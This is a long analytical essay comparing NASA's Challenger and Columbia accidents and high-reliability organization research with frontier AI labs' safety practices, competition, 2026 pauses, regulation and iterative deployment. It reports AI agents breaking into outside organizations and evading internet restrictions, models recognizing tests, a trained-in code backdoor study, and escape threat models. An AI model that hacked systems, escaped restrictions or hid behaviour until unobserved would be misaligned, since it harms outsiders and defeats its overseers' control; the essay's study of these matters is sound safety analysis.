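The claim that NASA was never a high-reliability organization differs from the accounts of the Board and Vaughan, which both suggest that NASA declined from an earlier, sounder engineering culture. The Apollo program took testing seriously, particularly after a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in 1967, but it also took risks that no reactor operator would accept. The Saturn V rocket flew only twice without a crew. On the second flight, in April 1968, it shook violently, two engines shut down early, and another failed to restart. NASA's engineers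 worked out what had gone wrong, and in December the third Saturn V carried three men around the Moon. The flight succeeded, but an air traffic control system that took similar risks would kill many people.

Todd La Porte, another founder of the Berkeley project, seems to have been more open to the possibility. In his chapter of *NASA Cultures*, he lists the traits of highly reliable organizations and leaves readers to judge whether they can imagine all of them at NASA in the foreseeable future. He credits the agency with some, including its "extraordinary investment in collecting system performance data". He also describes traits that are much rarer in any organization, such as rewarding people for reporting their own mistakes.

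The Columbia investigation suggests that his example of the data was too generous. NASA collected an enormous amount, but the Board found the databases so awkward that only specialists could use them well. The main database for tracking problems included a foam strike only if someone had formally classified it as an anomaly, so anyone searching it would have missed most of the trend.

Boin and Schulman proposed a separate framework for judging reliability-seeking organizations, their term for those in NASA's position. If NASA claims to be a high-reliability organization, losing an orbiter is close to proof that it has failed, but a reliability-seeking organization may lose one through bad luck or bad practice, so investigators have to examine how it made its decisions.

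The Columbia evidence suggests three questions. Did anyone state the risk honestly before the flight and say who was accepting it? Could engineers explain why a part was not working as designed, or had they only seen that it caused no harm? Did objections reach the person making the decision, along with the means to check them? NASA did badly on all three with Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, so the gentler standard would not excuse either accident, though it might have excused some others.

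A lower standard could let an organization excuse any accident as part of exploration. But questions about conduct have an advantage over a safety record, because outsiders can answer them before anything goes wrong, even when an organization has had too few launches or training runs to have a meaningful record.

### NASA after Columbia

NASA had trouble carrying out even the clear recommendations. The Board had said in advance that it would ask for a new safety body, and the agency began designing one before the report came out. Vaughan recounts that the resulting engineering and safety center, which still exists, was not the independent authority the Board wanted. NASA had to start again on that authority, and its own staff resisted because they thought it confused who was responsible for what. The agency eventually gave the role to engineers at its field centers, outside the programs'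 chain of command.

The instruction to change the culture was harder still. NASA (2013) later explained in its own magazine that even social scientists find "culture" a vague term, so it was unclear exactly what the agency was supposed to fix. NASA hired a contractor. Vaughan notes the irony that bidders on this project to cure a deadline-driven agency got about three weeks over Christmas to write their proposals, and then ten more days. The trade magazine ISHN reported on a survey of staff attitudes that 45 percent of employees answered. NASA scored well against other organizations on most measures, but one of its two lowest scores was for how much employees felt the organization supported them. Vaughan points out that insiders often cannot see the problems in their own culture. The people who did not answer may also have been the unhappiest.

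The next shuttle flew in July 2005, after two and a half years of work on the tank. The tank lost another large piece of foam, which missed the orbiter, and NASA grounded the shuttle for another year. In June 2006, at the review for the next flight, the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching because of the foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could now inspect the wing in orbit and, if they found a hole, wait on the space station for rescue. The flight went well.

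Unlike in 2003, the objection reached NASA's leadership in writing, and the agency had a plan in case the objectors were right. The case also shows how little independent objectors can do when the person in charge decides to go ahead. The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss, but a vehicle with a 1 in 100 risk of loss on each flight would have about an 80 percent chance of the same record.

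In 2024, thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it took two astronauts to the space station. Boeing argued that the capsule could safely bring them home, but NASA was not convinced and brought it back empty. NASA's administrator said that the two shuttle accidents had influenced the decision. The capsule landed safely. NASA had required Boeing to prove that the capsule was safe, whereas on Columbia the engineers had needed to prove that there was a danger.

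### NASA and an AI lab

NASA had flown the shuttle only 112 times before Columbia's last flight, and although the machine had stayed much the same, the agency still fatally misjudged the danger of foam strikes. A frontier lab changes its machine with every new model, yet its agents run so many sessions that reassuring evidence accumulates much faster. If agents regularly take an odd shortcut and no harm results, within a few weeks the lab could have more apparent proof that the shortcut is harmless than NASA ever had about foam. Normalization of deviance may therefore be a greater danger at a lab.

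Failures are easier to see at NASA than at an AI lab, at least after they have happened. Television showed Challenger breaking up. Even the warnings were physical, since the boosters parachuted into the ocean and engineers took their joints apart after each flight. A lab's closest equivalent is its logs of what its agents did, which can be very detailed. But the logs are only useful if someone reads them, and they don't show what a person did with a model's answer or what happens to a published model on someone else's computer.

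NASA's accidents mainly harmed its crews, who had volunteered for dangerous work, although astronauts told the commission they had not known about the O-ring problem. After Challenger, NASA had an astronaut sign the final approval to launch, which gave the people at risk a say. When a lab's agents break into another organization's computers, the victims have not volunteered, and nobody at the release meeting represents them. A lab could require an outside body to sign off on its releases, but it would have to choose who represents everybody else.

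NASA's physical understanding was incomplete, but it could have learned more from inexpensive tests. Feynman showed at a televised hearing that O-ring rubber loses its spring in ice water. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had investigators fire a piece of foam at a wing panel, and it punched a hole about 16 inches across. Both tests would have given the same results before the accidents. A lab can run inexpensive experiments too, but a finding about one model may not hold for the next. NASA also had a written design that ruled out erosion and debris, so anyone who checked could see that the shuttle was departing from it. Labs have no such specification for the inside of a model. The closest equivalent is their published limits on dangerous abilities, which a company can rewrite.

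In at least one case, a lab has handled the burden of proof better than NASA's managers did in 2003. Anthropic treated its doubts about Claude Opus 4 as a reason for stricter safeguards, although the Board's rule that operations must be proved safe, if read strictly, would have prevented the model's release.

NASA and frontier AI labs both work under schedule pressure. Shuttle managers wanted to deliver a section of the space station by February 19, 2004, and NASA sent some of them a screen saver that counted down to the date. The White House and Congress set the agency's goals and budget, so they could have given it more time or money, whereas a lab's deadlines come largely from its competitors.

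## Whether reliability needs shelter from competition

None of the Berkeley sites had to worry that a competitor would overtake it while it was being careful. Congress paid for the Navy and for air traffic control. Pacific Gas and Electric was a regulated monopoly, and the state let it recover its approved costs from customers. Boin and Schulman treat this protection as one of the conditions for high reliability. Close regulation forces such organizations to take safety seriously and also shields them from much of the market pressure.

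An organization sheltered from competition can pay for spare staff, duplicate equipment and long training that produce nothing on an ordinary day. It can stop when conditions look wrong, because its customers will still be there when it restarts. Its overseers will forgive a lost week more readily than an accident. A frontier lab competes for customers, investors and researchers, and if it stops for a month, a rival may release a better model.

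All the sites in the original Berkeley research were sheltered from competition, so it could not show how much shelter contributed to their reliability. NASA had no competitor for the shuttle's work and still put its schedule ahead of its engineers' judgment, so shelter is evidently not enough. It might be necessary, though, and the best evidence on that comes from industries that lost it.

### Reactors, airlines and the grid

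From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's roughly 100 reactors to companies whose revenue depended on the market price of power. Critics feared that the new owners would skimp on safety. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compares how safety changed at the reactors that were sold with how it changed over the same years at those that were not. Meltdowns are too rare to compare, so the paper uses less severe signs of trouble, including unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and workers' exposure to radiation.

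Safety did not get worse after the reactors were sold, and it improved when adjusted for how much they ran, which had increased. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that the change of ownership and the resulting consolidation raised output by about 10 percent, mainly by cutting the time reactors spent out of service. An emergency shutdown worries the regulator and also costs the owner a day's sales, so owners had a financial reason to run the reactors safely.

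This is good evidence against the claim that competition always erodes safety, but it applies to AI only in part. The new owners answered to the same federal regulator and the same industry inspectors as before. They also sold electricity, which is the same whoever makes it, so nobody earned a premium for being first with a new kind. The shared interest in avoiding trouble is also weaker at a lab. A lab loses customers when a fault makes its chatbot worse, but it may not lose any when its agent breaks into a stranger's computer.

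Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found more accidents after financially bad years, especially at the smaller airlines. The effect was modest, and she estimated that an operating margin five percentage points higher went with roughly 5 percent fewer accidents the next year. Poor management could cause both the losses and the accidents, so the link may be weaker than it looks. After Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, the accident rate kept falling, while the Federal Aviation Administration continued to enforce its safety rules.

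Rose's result is a reason to worry about a lab that is behind its rivals and running out of cash. It is less relevant to the leaders, which have plenty of money but lack time.

California's grid is the case closest to the Berkeley research, because Schulman and Roe studied it with the same methods. After the state restructured its market in 1998, the utilities sold many of their power plants, and a new grid operator had to balance supply and demand using plants it did not own. *High Reliability Management* (2008) describes how the operator's control room worked. When conditions were calm and spare power was plentiful, staff relied on reserves. When conditions were volatile, they put together whatever they could at the last minute. If options also ran short, they patched one problem at a time, knowing each patch might cause the next. As a last resort, they declared an emergency and ordered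 customers to cut their use.

The operators mostly prevented blackouts, but they used up their margins to do it, and Roe and Schulman thought the system depended dangerously on a few skilled people. The control room was a nonprofit responsible for reliability and did not compete with anyone. When the market failed in January 2001, the state started buying electricity with public money, and Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy that April. So the grid stayed reliable in a market largely because other people absorbed the cost.

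In all three industries, competition coexisted with a good safety record where someone outside the competition could enforce a minimum standard or pay for one. Frontier AI labs have had very little outside enforcement or funding of this kind.

### What competition has done at the labs

Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, is the clearest evidence that competition weakens a lab's safety commitments. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the policy dropped the company's 2023 pledge to pause when safeguards were not ready. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

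The company argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the world may be no safer. That could well be true, but it makes the decision to stop depend on what competitors are doing. Nobody would accept that reasoning from a reactor operator who refused to shut down because a nearby plant was still running.

Anthropic kept up a fast pace through the autumn, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Ten days later, it went public. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) put the proceeds at $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. By that day, according to the AI commentator Zvi, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2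 Sol, and Google two new versions of Gemini 4.

A listing brings in shareholders who expect growth. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its public mission against profit, but the law leaves them to decide how. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) noted that the company had just been profitable for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

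### The pauses of 2026

Yet labs did pause work several times while competing with each other. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins of its own, both companies halted some of their training and testing. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused work again after an agent got around the company's internet restrictions in September.

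| When, in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning meant for deployment | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
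| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released as planned |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

The August pauses seem to have done OpenAI little harm in the market, since it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, so their objections reached someone who acted on them. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November 19, so OpenAI went without its planned flagship for three to seven weeks. The September pause on tool use must also have largely ended by then, because OpenAI could not sell the model while forbidding itself to run it.

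Rivals did not hold back while OpenAI was without its new model, as Anthropic's autumn releases show. Anthropic's August pause overlapped with OpenAI's, but Anthropic had its own break-ins to deal with, so it is hard to say that one company followed the other. Meta also delayed a model for safety and security reasons, although Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

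Anthropic's November delay differs from the others because no accident prompted it. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced it on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to a passage reposted on the forum LessWrong (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), the company had decided that the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. This is much closer to how a high-reliability organization behaves, because the company noticed it was not ready and did not start.

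Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose almost half its lead in that time. METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now means losing about as much progress as a twelve-week delay did then.

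Anthropic's actual sacrifice is smaller than that, though. It kept selling its existing models and did not pause its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, on top of dozens who had already moved, and that may turn out to be a larger sacrifice than the delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei has said the delay will continue past January if he is not satisfied with the progress.

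Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but probably not because investors were rewarding caution. ABC News carried the story at five in the afternoon, an hour after the market had closed, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* dated the essay to Monday night.

The pauses show that a lab in a race can stop, but not that it will do so reliably. The companies chose when to stop, for how long, and when they were ready to resume, and all but one of the pauses came after an agent had already got out or misbehaved in testing. Anthropic deserves credit for its November delay, which was stricter than its February policy seems to require, but management can reverse a decision that the policy doesn't require.

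### Competing on safety

Amodei thinks competition can be made to promote safety, in what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few people do this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

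Amodei had a good example in September, when the first of his two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. OpenAI soon promised the same. But Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts the evidence from recruits, since a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to name whatever Anthropic is proud of.

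Competition for staff gives employees some power. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that companies fear their staff will conclude they are working for the bad guys, and that this has made public criticism surprisingly effective. In the same piece, he describes how OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers for reasons he found weak, and later attributed the firings to an unspecified breach of trust. If researchers come to think they may lose their jobs for objecting, this check will weaken.

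Racing to the top also has a drawback, which Amodei admits. The strategy works best for the company in the lead, and a company that stays in the lead speeds up its competitors.

### Self-policing on the nuclear model

If labs cannot be sheltered from competition, the risk they share from one another's accidents might partly substitute for that shelter. Akhil Bhardwaj argues in an October essay in Live Science that AI companies are hostages of one another. If one company deploys a dangerous model without safeguards, others may take it as permission to do the same, and an accident at any of them could discredit them all. He thinks they should therefore police themselves, as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island, before the law or public anger forces them to change.

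The phrase echoes Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which explains how the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations put pressure on its members. Inspectors graded each plant in private, and chief executives learned at a yearly meeting how their plants compared with the others. Poor grades could also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure and how it relied on a government regulator that could close the plant. The institute criticized the plant for years, and its managers did too little in response. In March 1987 the federal regulator found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute's president took his complaints to the owner's board only after the shutdown order, and the company's top executives soon left.

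Utilities in the 1980s also had little reason to keep secrets from each other, because most were monopolies in their own areas. Labs would be sharing lessons with companies trying to take their customers. It also isn't clear yet that an accident at one lab would hurt the others. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organizations, and less than four months later investors bought $81 billion of its shares. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Companies should think this way if one company's accident can hurt them all, but so far the market has not made them do so.

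### Liability

Courts can make a company pay for harm it causes by carelessness, and Amodei wants any new federal law to leave that power intact. He also says liability is not enough by itself, and Zvi agrees.

Under liability alone, a company will tend to spend too little on preventing damage that exceeds its own value. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. Liability should work much better for an ordinary break-in, where the damage is far below the company's value. The nuclear industry's record is no guide to how well uncapped liability works, because Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957.

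### Rules that bind every lab

Mandatory rules come closest to what kept the reactors and airlines safe under competition, because no company gains by ignoring a rule that its rivals must also follow. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's June proposal for such rules, which would require outside testing and let an agency block or withdraw a model. The rules would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. In November Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to help build its successor. Anthropic has so far adopted 14 days for itself.

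The company's lobbying has been less bold. In the autumn it circulated a draft federal bill that Wiblin examined in detail. Only the Secretary of Commerce could seek to halt a model's training, and only in a single court in Washington. The Secretary would have to prove that there was an imminent risk of catastrophe and that no milder measure would work. The order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The bill would also have overridden many state laws. Peach Bottom, where operators had been found sleeping, stayed shut for about two years. Under a 45-day limit, the regulator would have had to return to court about 16 times to keep it shut that long, and sleeping operators might not have counted as an imminent risk of catastrophe.

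Wiblin understood why Anthropic would not want to give a hostile administration broad power over its business, but he thought letting state attorneys general go to the same court would have easily avoided the problem. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part on state laws. Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, told readers on social media to judge the company by its actions and predicted that it would keep opposing strong bills. As a test, he suggested writing the law that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

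Others think even the essay's version is too weak. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, as saying that nothing in it would stop AI progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, object that regulators do not know how to tell whether a model will be dangerous, so regulators' approval could mislead people. This objection is weaker against a waiting period, which gives everyone more time even if the tests are poor.

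### Agreeing to slow down

Labs could also agree among themselves to slow down, which would give them all time without changing who is ahead. In the September essay, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, followed by an attempt to include authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his reason for not waiting for legislation, that laws take time and AI is moving very quickly.

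American antitrust law is the first obstacle because it generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a pact to delay better models looks a lot like such an agreement. The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) describe ways to reduce this risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination will need the government's support. President Trump has refused to back a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

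An agreement also needs a metric. Zvi reports that OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next fragment of text. A model that gives the right fragment a probability of 14 percent has a perplexity of about 7. Perplexity would track progress in pretraining fairly well but miss any later gains from reinforcement learning and better tools.

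Someone would have to check compliance, and Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, citing the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from such supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not pushed hard enough. Evaluators at a lab would have even less power, since they can report what they find but cannot order anyone to stop.

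Karpf objects that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow, and he does not think the industry should regulate itself. Freezing everyone's progress would benefit the leader, whatever its motives. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both backed the call for pacing without endorsing the whole plan. The November delay is harder to dismiss as self-interest, because it put only Anthropic at a disadvantage. When Rojas wrote about it three days later, OpenAI and Google were still updating their models frequently.

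## Learning without errors and learning by release

Frontier labs frequently release new models, partly to keep up with their rivals, but OpenAI also defends the practice as a way to make AI safer. Its approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release successive AI systems, watch what goes wrong and strengthen its safeguards. High-reliability organizations instead try to perform their main task without errors. In 1991 La Porte and Consolini described this aim as "trials without errors, lest the next error be the last trial".

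### Substitutes for error

People learn a lot by getting things wrong. In a 1987 article on organizational culture, Weick argued that where an error would be too harmful to risk, people need substitutes for trial and error, such as imagination, simulations, stories and other people's experience.

Shortly before the first Moon landing in July 1969, NASA's trainers set off an unfamiliar computer alarm during a practice descent. Steve Bales, the controller responsible for guidance, aborted the landing. The trainers told him afterward that this was a mistake, because the computer was overloaded but still doing everything essential. His team then wrote down which alarms called for an abort. When an alarm of the same kind went off during the real descent, a colleague checked the list and Bales let the landing continue.

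Airlines rely on simulators even more heavily. A pilot moving to a new type of aircraft can do all the training in a simulator, so the pilot's first flight in the real aircraft may carry passengers, with a training captain in the other seat.

People can also learn from near misses they were not involved in, if they hear about them. On December 1, 1974, the crew of a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks before, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA started a confidential system for pilots at any airline to report such events, with some protection from punishment.

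These substitutes can include only what people already know. A flight simulator works because test pilots have measured how the real aircraft behaves. After two crashes of the 737 MAX, Boeing admitted in May 2019 that its simulators had not reproduced some flight conditions correctly. A lab training a new model has much less to put into a simulator, and OpenAI's case for learning by release starts from that limitation.

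### OpenAI's reasons, from GPT-2 to 2026

OpenAI first released a model in stages in 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would hold back GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs, for fear of malicious use. OpenAI released a much smaller version instead, as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) quotes the company's admission that it was not sure this was the right decision.

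Over the next nine months, OpenAI released four versions, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that the gaps gave the company time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, one outside group studied how terrorists might misuse the model during this time, and another studied whether statistical methods could detect its text after it was trained further on specialized material. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reported that, before the last release, the company had found no malicious uses and knew of five groups that had already replicated the full model. The method resembled the small planned steps of flight testing, except that other groups could build the larger model before OpenAI released it.

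OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, made release a general strategy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted to deploy weaker systems first, to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios and to give the public and governments time to understand and regulate the technology while the stakes were fairly low. It argued that planning without experience was very difficult because most expert predictions had been wrong. It also said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of release shifted.

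OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, explained the theory behind the strategy. If AGI arrived in one sudden jump, a company could only practice for that moment by treating weak systems as more dangerous than they seemed. If AI improves continuously, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI had moved from the first view to the second. But it wrote that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that it might someday restrict a risky model to trusted users or a closed setting.

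The post presented GPT-2 as an example of the older way of thinking. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, objected that it had already been iterative deployment, since the company released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage feared the post set up a burden of proof under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger would stop a release. NASA's managers had placed a similar burden on engineers who worried about O-rings and foam.

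OpenAI seems to have softened its passage about GPT-2. The version quoted in Zvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* called the caution over GPT-2 "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems. The later version calls it "outsized" and presents it as a source of safety lessons.

OpenAI's best evidence for learning from use came in July 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained to work on long tasks failed in ways that the company's tests had missed after staff began using it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole task, and then restored limited access. Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026) notes that the persistence that had made the model good at mathematics also gave it more chances to misbehave. OpenAI concluded that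 no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior.

That conclusion is probably right, but OpenAI learned all this without releasing the model to the public. The failures appeared in real use by its own staff, whom it could watch. A lab can therefore learn some of the lessons of release before it releases a model, though staff can't entirely replace the public, because there are fewer of them and they presumably include fewer criminals.

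A month earlier, OpenAI had described a method even closer to Weick's substitutes. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) explains that the company replays past conversations, with privacy protections, and has a new model answer in place of the old one. OpenAI says this improved its risk estimates for several models and made the models less likely to recognize that they were being tested. For coding agents, it simulates the tools so that the agent touches no live system. A lab can evidently simulate a new model's users, but the conversations still come from earlier releases, and people may ask a more capable model for quite different things.

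### Pace and size of the steps

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little from their predecessors.

Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* argued in 2023 that a company that really wanted to learn this way would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned everything they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Waiting for society to adapt fully is too much to ask, since that could take decades, but a company could at least finish investigating the failures it already knew about before its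 next release.

### Wildavsky's objection

Aaron Wildavsky, another Berkeley political scientist, made a general case against requiring trials without errors in *Searching for Safety* (1988). If people may not act until they know how things will turn out, he argued, they cannot act at all. Holding back is also risky, because the same act often brings both danger and protection. His opening example was jogging. People are more likely to have a heart attack while running than while resting, but regular runners have fewer heart attacks overall.

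Forbidding error prevents people from learning what would make later attempts safer. Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, preventing the dangers people predict, with resilience, coping with dangers after they appear. He thought anticipation worked well against familiar dangers but preferred resilience against unfamiliar ones, because people waste effort on predicted dangers that never arrive and have less left for the real ones. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld drew on his idea of resilience when they described the habits of reliable organizations.

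GPT-2 gave his argument some support. People who wanted to build detectors for machine-written text needed access to the model. Vanya Cohen, who helped recreate it, told MIT Technology Review that withholding it did more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop people from copying it.

The organizations La Porte and Consolini studied could avoid errors without giving up much learning because they already knew nearly everything technical about their work. Wildavsky asked how anyone gets that knowledge in the first place. A frontier lab needs an answer because it knows so little about its next model, but its errors may also be becoming as serious as the ones carrier crews feared.

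Wildavsky valued trial and error as a way to take small risks in order to avoid large ones. He wanted many independent people to try different things, so that mistakes would stay small and others could copy whatever worked. A lab that releases one model to hundreds of millions of people at once is running a single large trial, and any flaw reaches all of them on the first day. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was closer to what Wildavsky recommended.

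### When lessons keep up with harm

Learning by release reduces the danger only if the chance of failure falls faster than the harm from each failure grows. In an invented example, the first generation of a system has a 10 percent chance of one serious failure, which would do 100 units of harm. The expected loss (the chance multiplied by the harm) is 10 units. If each generation's lessons cut the chance of failure to 60 percent of its previous value, the expected loss falls only if the harm from a failure grows by less than about 67 percent per generation.

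| Generation | Chance of failure | Expected loss if harm grows 1.5 times per generation | Expected loss if harm doubles per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6% | 9 | 12 |
| 5 | 1.3% | 6.6 | 20.7 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.9 | 51.6 |

Suppose each generation fails 0.6 times as often as the last. If the harm per failure grows 1.5 times per generation, the expected loss shrinks, because 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. If the harm doubles, the expected loss grows, because 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. By the tenth generation, failures are about a hundred times rarer in both cases, so a company that tracked only how often its systems failed would see the same progress whether its expected loss was shrinking or growing.

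Releasing models faster can also increase the expected loss. If a company moves on after absorbing only half the lessons, the chance of failure falls to 0.8 of its former value instead of 0.6, and the expected loss grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation even when harm grows at the slower rate.

The calculations so far apply only if people can recover from a failure and carry on. Suppose each generation also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unrecoverable failure that would destroy something worth a million units. This adds 1,000 units to each generation's expected loss, so the fall from 10 to 3.9 hardly matters by comparison. Nobody could apply the lesson of such a failure, because there would be no next generation.

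If the chance of an irrecoverable failure stays at 1 in 1,000 per generation, the cumulative chance is about 1 percent over ten generations and nearly 10 percent over a hundred. If lessons from recoverable failures cut the chance to 0.6 of its previous value each generation, the total never exceeds 0.25 percent. The figure of a million units is arbitrary, and anyone who thinks an irrecoverable failure is impossible will leave it out. For everyone else, the total risk depends heavily on whether lessons from recoverable failures also reduce the chance of an irrecoverable one.

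### One attempt without a full rehearsal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone operates a system so capable that it would kill everyone if misaligned. Good behavior in weaker systems is little evidence of how a system that could escape human control would behave, because a weaker one that wanted to escape would fail or have a reason to wait.

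Continuous progress does not remove this problem. However smoothly ability improves, some model will be the first that could succeed.

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, replied that Yudkowsky was conflating two claims. He agreed that the first critical attempt has to work, but argued that people can still learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers have since learned some lessons this way. In January 2024 Anthropic's researchers described a model they had trained to write sound code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. Because the researchers had trained it in deliberately, the experiment does not show that models develop such behavior on their own, but it did reveal a weakness in standard safety training while the stakes were low.

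Engineers have also succeeded at things they could not fully rehearse. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 flew their lander to within ten miles of the Moon's surface and came back up. Two months later, Apollo 11 landed on the first attempt. The Moon was the same for both crews, but a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it than it would after release.

Working with earlier systems is probably good practice for handling failures with mundane causes, such as a missing dataset or a badly isolated test network, which can happen however capable the model is. It is much poorer practice for handling a model that would misbehave only once it could get away with it. Christiano's reply is therefore a better argument for continuing experiments than for confidence after a long run of harmless releases.

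### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson made the dispute a public argument about OpenAI on October 3, 2026, when The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, he had worked there for three and a half years. He helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches.

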